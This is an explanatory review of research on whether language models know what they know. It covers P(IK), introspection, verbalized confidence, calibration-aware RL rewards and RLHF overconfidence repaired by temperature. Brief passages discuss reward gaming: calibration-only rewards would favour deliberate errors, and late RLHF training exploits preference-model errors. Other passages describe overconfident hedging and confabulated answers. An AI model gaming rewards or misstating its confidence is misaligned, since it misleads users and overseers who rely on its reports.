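Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that tests like this can hide privileged access. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's as it finished reading the question. On about 80% of factual questions, paired models were either both right or both wrong. So if Gemma's activity contains a sign that Gemma knows an answer, that sign will usually predict Llama's success too. A classifier that uses Gemma's activity can then look as good at predicting Llama's success as one that uses Llama's, because Gemma's private information about itself substitutes for Llama's.

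This stand-in fails on questions where the two models differ. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers on all questions but also scored them separately on those where the models differ, much as the 2022 test did. The table gives the AUROC from a model's own activity minus the best AUROC from another model's, averaged over layers.

| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
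|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

All four models had a statistically significant advantage on the TriviaQA disagreements, but none had one on the mathematical problems in MATH. The TriviaQA advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it reflects each model's attempt to retrieve a fact from memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem.

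This is better evidence of model-specific information than the 2022 experiments provided, but the information is not very useful. The published differences imply that on the TriviaQA disagreements, a classifier using a model's own activity had an AUROC of only about 0.49 to 0.57, or about 0.53 to 0.61 with the best layer instead of the average. The test also favours self-prediction, because whenever the two models disagree, an outside model's sign that it knows the answer predicts the wrong result. Some of the measured gap therefore comes from the outside predictor being misled rather than from the model predicting itself well, but this can't explain all of it, since the same procedure showed no advantage in mathematics.

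### Predicting behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as giving in to pressure or breaking a rule. They tested twelve model configurations from six developers on nine evaluations. In one, a user insists that the model's correct answer to a question is wrong, and the researchers measure how often the model gives in in each MMLU subject. They then ask the model to predict these rates, and score it by the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

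| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the exact items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact items (averaged) | +0.35 |

Averaging several predictions cancels out some of their errors, which raises the last figure for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. A fairer comparison is between how well one model's answers match its own behaviour and how well they match the behaviour of other models. With the exact items, these correlations were +0.27 and +0.25. The answers apparently described AI assistants in general, with almost nothing specific to the model giving them.

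Most of these evaluations don't concern factual knowledge, so they provide little direct evidence about P(IK). The exception is the one that measured accuracy in each MMLU subject. When models had seen the questions, their predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of +0.43 with that accuracy, compared with +0.40 for their predictions about AI agents in general. The measured accuracy of the other models correlated much more strongly, at +0.83. Largely the same subjects are hard for different models, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model.

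Self-knowledge could still matter for individual questions. Two models that each answer 70% of history questions correctly may succeed on different ones, and P(IK) gives a value for every question. Models were also trained to produce P(IK), while the models in this comparison had no special training in predicting their own performance.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. P(IK) training has a similar complication, since its labels describe the model before the training changed its parameters.

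### Known and unknown names

Research on models' internal activity suggests a possible source for the model-specific part of P(IK). *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes work on two Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate patterns. Some patterns were active when a prompt named something familiar to the model, and others when it named something unfamiliar. As a check, the researchers used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, and found that the "unknown" patterns were active more often and the "known" patterns less often.

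Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how similar signals affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. By default, a circuit leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question mentions the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the name is unknown, as with Michael Batkin, the circuit stays active and the model declines.

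The researchers also interfered with these signals. When they switched on the "known answer" signal for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. Similar failures happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The signal then suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so other mechanisms may also be involved.

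Such a familiarity signal might explain why the 2022 gap was so small. Famous names are common in almost any large collection of text, so mostly the same names would have been familiar to models A and B. The signal would then look much like general question difficulty, except for names that appeared far more often in one model's training text than in the other's. This explanation is a guess, since the 2022 experiments did not examine the models' internal activity. But Ashuach and colleagues found that their classifiers could achieve a substantial part of their success on factual questions using only the names and nouns in the question.

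### Whether this counts as introspection

A model may recognise a name without checking what it knows about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Similarly, a librarian can guess, often correctly, that a library has a book because its author is famous, without looking at the shelves.

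Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective only if the report is accurate and depends causally on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model also can't have inferred the state from its own output, and it must have an internal representation of being in that state. Lindsey's experiments do not directly demonstrate this last condition.

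The Batkin experiment shows why causal dependence matters. When the researchers changed the signal for a known answer, the model behaved as if it knew which sport Batkin played, although its knowledge of Batkin had not changed. The signal determined whether the model would answer, regardless of whether it knew the answer.

P(IK) is often accurate, and since the model estimates it before answering, it can't be inferred from the answer. The 2022 experiments did not test whether P(IK) depends on the model knowing the relevant fact. A test could remove a fact from a model while leaving the name in the question just as familiar. If P(IK) stayed the same, it would be tracking familiarity.

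A model's clear advantage in predicting itself would not prove that it introspects. Lindsey discusses an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. Critics replied that models generally predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself. On Lindsey's reading, a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but it can use them to predict itself without any explicit awareness of its own processing. Model B's advantage in the 2022 exchange could have arisen in the same way.

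Lindsey did find some reports that depended on internal states. Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Opus 4.1 reported the injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Because the concepts were inserted artificially, these experiments don't show whether a model can check its memory for a fact before answering.

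## GPT-3 stating its confidence in words

P(True) and P(IK) are probabilities that researchers extract from a model and ordinary users never see. Lin and colleagues instead trained GPT-3 to write its confidence next to its answer. The stated confidence was informative on one set of unfamiliar arithmetic questions, but on another it was no better than giving every question the same confidence.

### Three probabilities for one answer

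Suppose GPT-3 is asked for 952 − 55 and answers 897, which is correct. Lin and colleagues compare three ways to attach a probability to that answer:

- The answer logit is the normalized probability that GPT-3 gives to the text "897" after the question. It needs no training.
- The indirect logit is the probability of "True" as the next token when the words "True/false:" follow the answer. It resembles P(True), but the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce it, using labels that marked each answer as right or wrong.
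- The verbalized probability is what GPT-3 writes after the word "Confidence:", such as "61%" or "Medium". This also took fine-tuning.

The answer logit is a poor measure of confidence when a question has many right answers. If asked to name any prime number below 208, a model might spread its probability evenly over 20 primes. It would be certain to answer correctly, but the answer logit would be only 5%. The other two methods avoid this problem because they estimate how likely the answer is to be right, not how likely the model was to pick it.

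### Training on GPT-3's own success rates

Lin and colleagues built a set of 21 arithmetic tasks called CalibratedMath. Seven form the training set, Add-subtract, which also includes rounding and continuing a sequence. Eight form a test set, Multiply-divide, which also includes percentages, fractions and remainders. The other six form a second test set, Multi-answer, with requests such as naming any perfect square below 100.

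Most tasks have several levels of difficulty, depending on the number of digits and how the numbers are written. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on Add-subtract and 65% on Multi-answer. If a model trained on Add-subtract kept the same confidence on Multi-answer, its confidence would therefore be far too low.

To make the labels, the researchers had GPT-3 answer 100 questions at each level of the training tasks, about 10,000 in all. They labeled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy at that level, so if it got 19 of the 100 right, all 100 answers got the label "19%".

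Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this method could give the correct answer to "10 × 10" a low label, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. In one of their training examples, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the label is 19%. Wrong answers to easy types of question get high labels for the same reason. A model that learned these labels perfectly could predict how hard each type of question is, but not whether a particular answer is right.

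Training on these labels can penalize better confidence estimates. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions right, both answers have the label 50%. Confidences of 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would be perfect, but they would increase the training loss. Lin and colleagues stopped training after about 2,700 examples because they found that, beyond that point, GPT-3 kept getting closer to the labels while its Brier score on individual answers stopped improving or got worse.

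The researchers also trained a version of GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Each of five words stood for a 20-point range, and the researchers scored it as the midpoint of that range. They tried the words "lowest" to "highest", but five first names, "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom", worked very slightly better, so the published results for "words" come from the model that used names. GPT-3 must have learned from the examples alone which names meant high confidence.

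### How well the confidence transferred

Lin and colleagues multiply their scores by 100. Their calibration error is the version of ECE that puts the same number of predictions in each bin. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, numbers | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
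| Verbalized, words | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant guess | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

The first two rows explain why the paper gives different scores for "verbalized probability" in its main results and in its later comparison with simpler models. Both sets of scores remain in the revision that Lin and colleagues posted in June 2022. An appendix shows that the main results use the version with numbers and the later comparison uses the version with words. Lin and colleagues say that the two versions perform similarly, but the Brier scores differ by 7 points on Multi-answer, and each version is better on one of the tests.

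The constant guess is the single probability that scores best on the training questions, which is GPT-3's average accuracy there. For a constant $c$ and an accuracy $a$ on the test, the calibration error is the distance between them, and

$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a) + (a-c)^2.$$

Solving this for both tests gives a constant of about 26%, and an average accuracy of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide.

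On Multi-answer, GPT-3's stated numbers scored 22.0, clearly better than the constant baseline's 34.1 (lower is better). But that baseline always says 26%, which makes it weak on a test where 58% of the answers are right. Always saying 50% would have scored 25.0, better than every row in the table except the stated numbers. Always saying 58%, which requires knowing the true accuracy in advance, would have scored 24.4. GPT-3's stated numbers did slightly better than that, so it had raised its confidence on easier questions and also had a little information about which answers were right, but it was still underconfident.

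On Multiply-divide, by contrast, the constant guess had a much lower calibration error than the stated numbers, 8.5 against 19.0, and a marginally better Brier score. Lin and colleagues point out that this test is close to the training set in difficulty, which favours a constant. Confidence stated in words rather than numbers beat the constant on Brier score, but both logit methods did better. The claim that verbalized probability generalizes well to both tests is fair for Multi-answer but overstated for Multiply-divide.

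The researchers also swapped the sets, training on Multiply-divide and testing on Multi-answer. The stated numbers then had a Brier score of 36.3, which is better than the constant guess's 40.1 but much worse than always answering 50%. One likely reason is that GPT-3 seldom got more than half the questions right at any level of Multiply-divide, so training labels above 50% were rare. The fine-tuned model seemed to write only percentages it had seen in training, which would leave it with few ways to express high confidence.

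### What GPT-3 had learned

In another experiment, instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, Lin and colleagues put up to 50 labelled examples in the prompt, drawing a new random set for each question. They averaged the five most probable confidence tokens, weighted by probability. Calibration was visibly poor with few examples, began to improve at 25, and at 50 was nearly as good as after fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues argue that 50 examples cover too few types of question to teach GPT-3 what makes arithmetic hard, so it must have relied on features it already had, and the examples only showed it how to use them. This is plausible, but examples also show the format and the usual range of confidence, which accounted for much of their benefit for P(True). The test was also a little easier than writing down one number, because the averaging used probabilities that GPT-3 had not stated.

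"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" discusses two less interesting explanations of its results, one of which is that GPT-3 simply learned to write out its answer logit. The scores are evidence against this, since GPT-3's stated confidence did much better than the answer logit on Multi-answer and worse on Multiply-divide. Across the levels of Multiply-divide, the two methods' errors were only moderately correlated. This evidence is fairly good, though half of it is GPT-3's failure to use a signal that would have helped on Multiply-divide.

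The other explanation is that GPT-3 learned simple rules, such as lowering its confidence when the numbers are long. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same labels, using the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On Multiply-divide, the regression had a Brier score of 17.7, against 12.7 for GPT-3 stating its confidence in words (lower is better). On Multi-answer the scores were nearly equal, at 29.7 and 29.0. GPT-3 stating its confidence as a number would have scored much better than the regression on Multi-answer, but its calibration error on Multiply-divide was slightly worse.

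The regression was also at a disadvantage because it was trained only on operations from Add-subtract, so it could not have learned that division is hard or that naming a prime is easy. GPT-3 may have learned this from its original training text. The comparison therefore rules out the explanation that GPT-3 relied on crude rules, but not that it relied on a general sense of how hard a question is. The same alternative explanation complicates the results for P(IK).

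Some direct evidence suggests that relevant features existed before the confidence training. Lin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, from a separate GPT-3 model that had never learned to state confidence. The classifier had a Brier score of 14.0 on Multiply-divide, only slightly better than the constant guess.

### An earlier chatbot that hedged

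In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020; journal version 2022), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues had already matched a chatbot's wording to its chance of being right. The chatbot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, answered 4.8% of trivia questions correctly but sounded confident on 29% of them, according to human annotators. Only 13.7% of those confident answers were right.

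The researchers trained a small network, the calibrator, to predict from BlenderBot's internal activity whether its answer was right. They also trained a version of the chatbot that could rephrase an answer to sound either sure or unsure. The system used the confident phrasing when the predicted chance of being right was above 37.5%. When asked what kind of animal a frogmouth is, the original chatbot said without hedging that it was a freshwater reptile-like creature. The new one said it was not sure but thought it was a freshwater fish. Both answers were wrong, because a frogmouth is a bird.

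With this system, the share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mostly because the chatbot sounded confident less often, in 72 of 3,793 answers instead of 1,062. The number of confident right answers fell from about 145 to 28, so the chatbot now hedged most of what it got right.

Mielke and colleagues also found that a separate language model could predict BlenderBot's successes almost as well from the words alone, without access to BlenderBot's internal activity. So the hedges may have reflected how hard the question was more than anything specific to BlenderBot. Lin and colleagues went further by having a single model write both the answer and a graded level of confidence.

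### Asking chat models for a number

By 2023, chat models could state a probability without special training. This was useful because, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, developers often hide a model's logits, and sampling many answers takes a lot of compute. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the stated probabilities were well calibrated in five models trained with RLHF, which tends to worsen the calibration of a model's token probabilities.

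For comparison, the researchers needed the probability each model assigned to its answer. Most developers did not publish token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. They then asked the models to state probabilities in two ways, with a single best guess and its probability or with four guesses and a probability for each.

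| ECE: sampled share / stated, one guess / stated, four guesses | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
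| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With one guess, the stated probability was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 cases. With four guesses, it was better calibrated in 14. Tian and colleagues compare the four-guess result to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. Reasoning step by step before answering did not help.

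Better calibration did not always mean better discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over all possible cut-offs. On TriviaQA, this average was lower when confidence was the probability the model stated with a single guess than when it was the answer's share of sampled responses. It fell from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama.

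The share of samples that give the same answer is also only a rough substitute for a token probability. Ten identical answers count as 100% confidence, and Claude's default settings exclude unlikely words, which makes samples agree more often. This may account for some of the overconfidence in the first figures. Using 20 samples for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference, so the small number of samples is probably not the main problem.

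Phrases were harder to interpret than numbers. The researchers had models choose from a list ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and converted each phrase to a probability using a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's ECE on SciQ was 0.148 with the survey values, but 0.028 when the researchers replaced them with GPT-4's actual accuracy for each phrase on other questions. Fitting the values this way is bound to lower ECE, but the size of the drop suggests that a reader who took GPT-4's phrases in their usual sense would have misjudged how often it was right.

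Xiong, Hu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They asked five models, including GPT-4, how confident they were in their answers to questions about arithmetic, law, ethics and other subjects. Most of the stated values were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. A model that never states a confidence below 80% and gets half its answers right has an ECE of at least 0.30.

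The stated values also barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison their AUROC was 0.522, where guessing would score 0.5, against 0.605 for methods that used the model's internal probabilities. Xiong and colleagues call the gap between the two narrow. They suggest that models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence.

They tried several prompts to reduce the overconfidence. With one, the model gave its confidence in each reasoning step and they multiplied the values, so ten steps at 95% gave 60% overall. Such prompts could lower ECE considerably, but they helped stronger models less, and wrong answers remained difficult to identify.

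The two studies are compatible. Tian and colleagues mostly tested factual recall and showed that stated confidence is better than a poor alternative, but it can still be badly calibrated. Even in their results, GPT-4's expected calibration error on TruthfulQA was 0.350 with one guess.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Lin and colleagues thought reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled than fine-tuning on their labels, but fine-tuning was easier with the tools that OpenAI offered. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, as with the Brier score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of reinforcement learning on a model that reasons before it answers.

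Standard training for such models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model was sure of, and the stated confidence has no effect. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the confidence. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward is then

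$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals $p$ and lowers the reward otherwise. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also encourages the model to give its best answer.

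This second property is easy to lose, because rewarding only accurate self-assessment would favour deliberate errors, as in the yes-or-no training by Park and colleagues. Under the negative Brier score alone, an absurd answer with a confidence of 0% would score a perfect 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being correct would average −0.24. According to Damani and colleagues, two earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone had this weakness. Adding a reward of 1 for correctness fixes the problem for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on its penalties. With the logarithmic score and the added reward, the honest attempt would average −0.07, still below the absurd answer's 0.

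The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Damani and colleagues tested whether it would by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
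|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. The correctness-only model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1, and its AUROC is 0.50, as one would expect if it stated 100% confidence every time.

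The new reward improved calibration more than reasoning about uncertainty did. The fully trained model writes an analysis of what could be wrong before it gives a number. When the researchers told it to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On unfamiliar tests, the method's ECE is still high at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. After training on mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness and the Brier score in the same way, and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

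### Does the wording match the model's uncertainty?

People using a model normally read sentences rather than percentages, so several recent studies test whether the model hedges when its answers to the same question vary. This property, called faithfulness in these studies, differs from calibration because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be faithful if it stated that answer firmly.

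Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. They split each response into $N$ claims and scored it as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathrm{conf}(A_n)$ is the share of 20 other sampled responses that support the claim $A_n$, and $\mathrm{dec}(A_n)$ is how firmly the response states that claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the firmness, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67. The final score gives equal weight to every level of confidence.

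When models were not told to express uncertainty, they rarely hedged, and their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Using the best of four simple instructions for each set of questions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

These scores look even worse when compared with those of some simple strategies. By the definition of the measure, a model that words everything firmly scores 0.5, one that picks its firmness at random scores 0.67, and one that hedges every claim to the same moderate degree scores 0.75. The last two strategies convey nothing about the model's uncertainty. A model could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.6 just by hedging more, without matching its hedges to its uncertainty.

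Liu and colleagues also report the correlation between how firmly a model words its answers and how confident it is, which a model can't improve by hedging indiscriminately. Calculated from dataset averages, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. This gives little sign that wording followed confidence, though averages can't show what happens from one question to the next.

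Methods for improving calibration did not always help. A prompt that told GPT-4o mini to list facts and reflect before giving its confidence lowered its faithfulness on a trivia test from 0.57 to 0.21. In Liu and colleagues' own method, another model writes instructions that tell the tested model to reflect on how sure it is. This method raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new responses 83% of the time. Some of that gain could come from more hedging overall.

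Training can link a model's stated uncertainty more directly to how much its answers vary. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, sample several answers to each question, measure how much the answers differ, and train the model to state that level of uncertainty. They apply the training only to the words that express uncertainty, not to the answer. Their measure treats 52 and 53 as different answers, whereas general measures of similarity in meaning may treat them as nearly the same.

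After this training, stated confidence followed correctness much more closely. When the researchers simply asked for a confidence, the rank correlation was 0.13 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Training raised these to 0.62 and 0.57. On mathematics the correlation reached 0.46, slightly below the 0.50 of a model fine-tuned on confidence labels. Shi and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.020 on mathematics. A score that low for predicting single right or wrong answers would require near-perfect discrimination, which is inconsistent with a correlation of 0.46, so it is probably based on success rates and not comparable with the other scores in this section.

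Training on this target teaches a model to sound certain about any mistake that it repeats in every sample. Semantic entropy also fails to detect these mistakes.

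## Overconfidence after RLHF and its repair by temperature

Most of the 2022 results concern base models, but the chat models people use have usually also had RLHF. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at RLHF versions of their models and found them very poorly calibrated, but dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Later studies found the same overconfidence in many other models. A single temperature usually helps them too, though the best value differs a lot between tasks.

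### A quick experiment

Kadavath and colleagues applied RLHF to their base models, following the procedure that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had described three months earlier in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People chat with a model, see two responses at each turn and choose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they try to provoke bad behaviour and mark the more harmful response. These choices train a preference model, whose scores serve as the reward.

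Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised that the RLHF model was poorly calibrated, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Nakkiran and colleagues later argued that only the text-prediction loss encourages calibration. Kadavath's group then divided the model's logits by a temperature of 2.5 on every test, which moved the calibration curves most of the way back to the diagonal.

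"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" calls this a quick experiment and doesn't explain how the researchers chose a temperature of 2.5. If they chose it by looking at the same three tests, some improvement was bound to follow, although a single number can't easily be fitted to three tests at once. They also warned that heavier RLHF might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could repair, and that methods such as P(True) might work less well after RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later confirmed the worry about P(True), finding it much worse calibrated in chat models than in their base versions.

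### What the temperature undoes

Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, and is right 60% of the time on questions like this. Suppose RLHF then raises each probability to the power 2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Raising them to that power gives 0.279, 0.018, 0.003 and 0.003, which rescale to 92%, 6%, 1% and 1%. The model picks the same option as before, so it is still right 60% of the time, but its confidence is 32 percentage points too high.

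Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ has the opposite effect, because

$$e^{z/T} = \left(e^{z}\right)^{1/T}.$$

A temperature of T = 2.5 raises every probability to the power 0.4 before rescaling. This cancels the earlier exponent of 2.5, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, and returns the model's probabilities to exactly 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%.

This repair works for a short list of answer letters but would ruin ordinary text generation. Suppose the model gives one token 90% and spreads the other 10% evenly over 10,000 tokens. At T = 2.5, the favoured token's share falls to about 1%, because each of the 10,000 others gains a little. The temperature therefore corrects the probabilities that researchers measure and leaves the text that users see unchanged.

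### The same sharpening in gender bias

Kadavath and colleagues noted that their result matched an earlier one on gender bias. Bai and colleagues had asked models to complete sentences such as "For work, the mother is a ...", using 12 pairs of gendered words and 76 occupations. For each occupation $O$, they averaged the log of the ratio between its probability after the female word and after the male word:

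$$B_O = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{(g_f,\,g_m)} \ln\frac{P(O \mid g_f)}{P(O \mid g_m)}.$$

The overall bias score is the average size of $B_O$, ignoring its sign.

RLHF models had higher bias scores than the models they started from, which Bai and colleagues had trained to imitate a base model whose prompt showed a helpful assistant at work. When they ran these starting models at a temperature of about 0.6, the scores closely matched those of the RLHF models. Lowering the temperature multiplies log ratios by roughly 1/T, so at 0.6 an occupation that was twice as probable after one word as after another becomes about 3.2 times as probable. The biases for individual occupations were also very strongly correlated before and after RLHF, which suggests that RLHF had mostly enlarged existing associations.

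Both results suggest that RLHF lowers a model's effective temperature, but by different amounts. Undoing a temperature of 0.6 takes a temperature of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, rather than 2.5. The tasks and starting models were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are an early sign that the right correction after RLHF is not always 2.5. Bai and colleagues also saw the bias of RLHF models grow with model size. They attributed this to having trained the larger models for longer, which would lower the effective temperature further.

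### When RLHF acts like a lower temperature

A short derivation shows when RLHF would sharpen a model in exactly this way. RLHF commonly maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the total at 1:

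$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \beta - \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the starting distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now suppose that the reward rises in a straight line with the starting model's log-probability, so that $r(x,y) = a \ln \pi_0(y \mid x) + b(x)$. The term $b(x)$ is the same for every answer to a question and drops out when the probabilities are rescaled. What remains is

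$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}.$$

Every probability has been raised to the same power, and a temperature of $T = 1 + a/\beta$ restores the original probabilities. For $T = 2.5$, $a$ must be 1.5 times $\beta$.

The assumption is reasonable as a tendency. If a base model is calibrated, its more probable answers are more often right, and people usually prefer right answers. But the relationship between probability and preference need not be linear, and its slope need not be the same for trivia as for logic problems.

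The derivation is also an idealization because Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001. In their system, a reward difference of $\Delta$ between two responses means that people should prefer the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. With a penalty this small, the formula would give T = 2.5 if people preferred the 60% answer to the 20% answer just 50.04% of the time. If they preferred it 62% of the time, the odds between the two answers would grow by a factor of $e^{500}$, and the model would never give the other one. The actual models cannot have been near this optimum. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

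Stopping the training early can do the work of the penalty. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales. After $n$ updates the model is

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\eta\, r(x,y)},$$

which has the same form as before, with $n\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. The temperature needed to undo it is $1 + a n \eta$, so it rises steadily as training goes on. The algorithm that Bai and colleagues used only approximates this, but the formula fits their observation that longer training looked like a lower temperature.

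On this account, heavier training would at first require only a larger temperature. The overconfidence would become harder to repair once the reward stopped tracking the base model's log-probabilities. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half and used only one of them as the reward. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used as the reward gave higher scores than the other. From then on, the language model was partly learning to exploit the errors of one preference model, and there is no reason to expect those errors to follow the base model's log-probabilities.

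### What a temperature cannot repair

Changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable, so it cannot raise accuracy or undo a change of answer. In the earlier question with options at 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, suppose people like the 20% option because it is a pleasant misconception. If its reward is $2\beta$ higher than the others', the optimum gives it 65% and leaves 26% for the option that started at 60%. Raising the temperature lowers the 65%, but the misconception remains the most probable answer.

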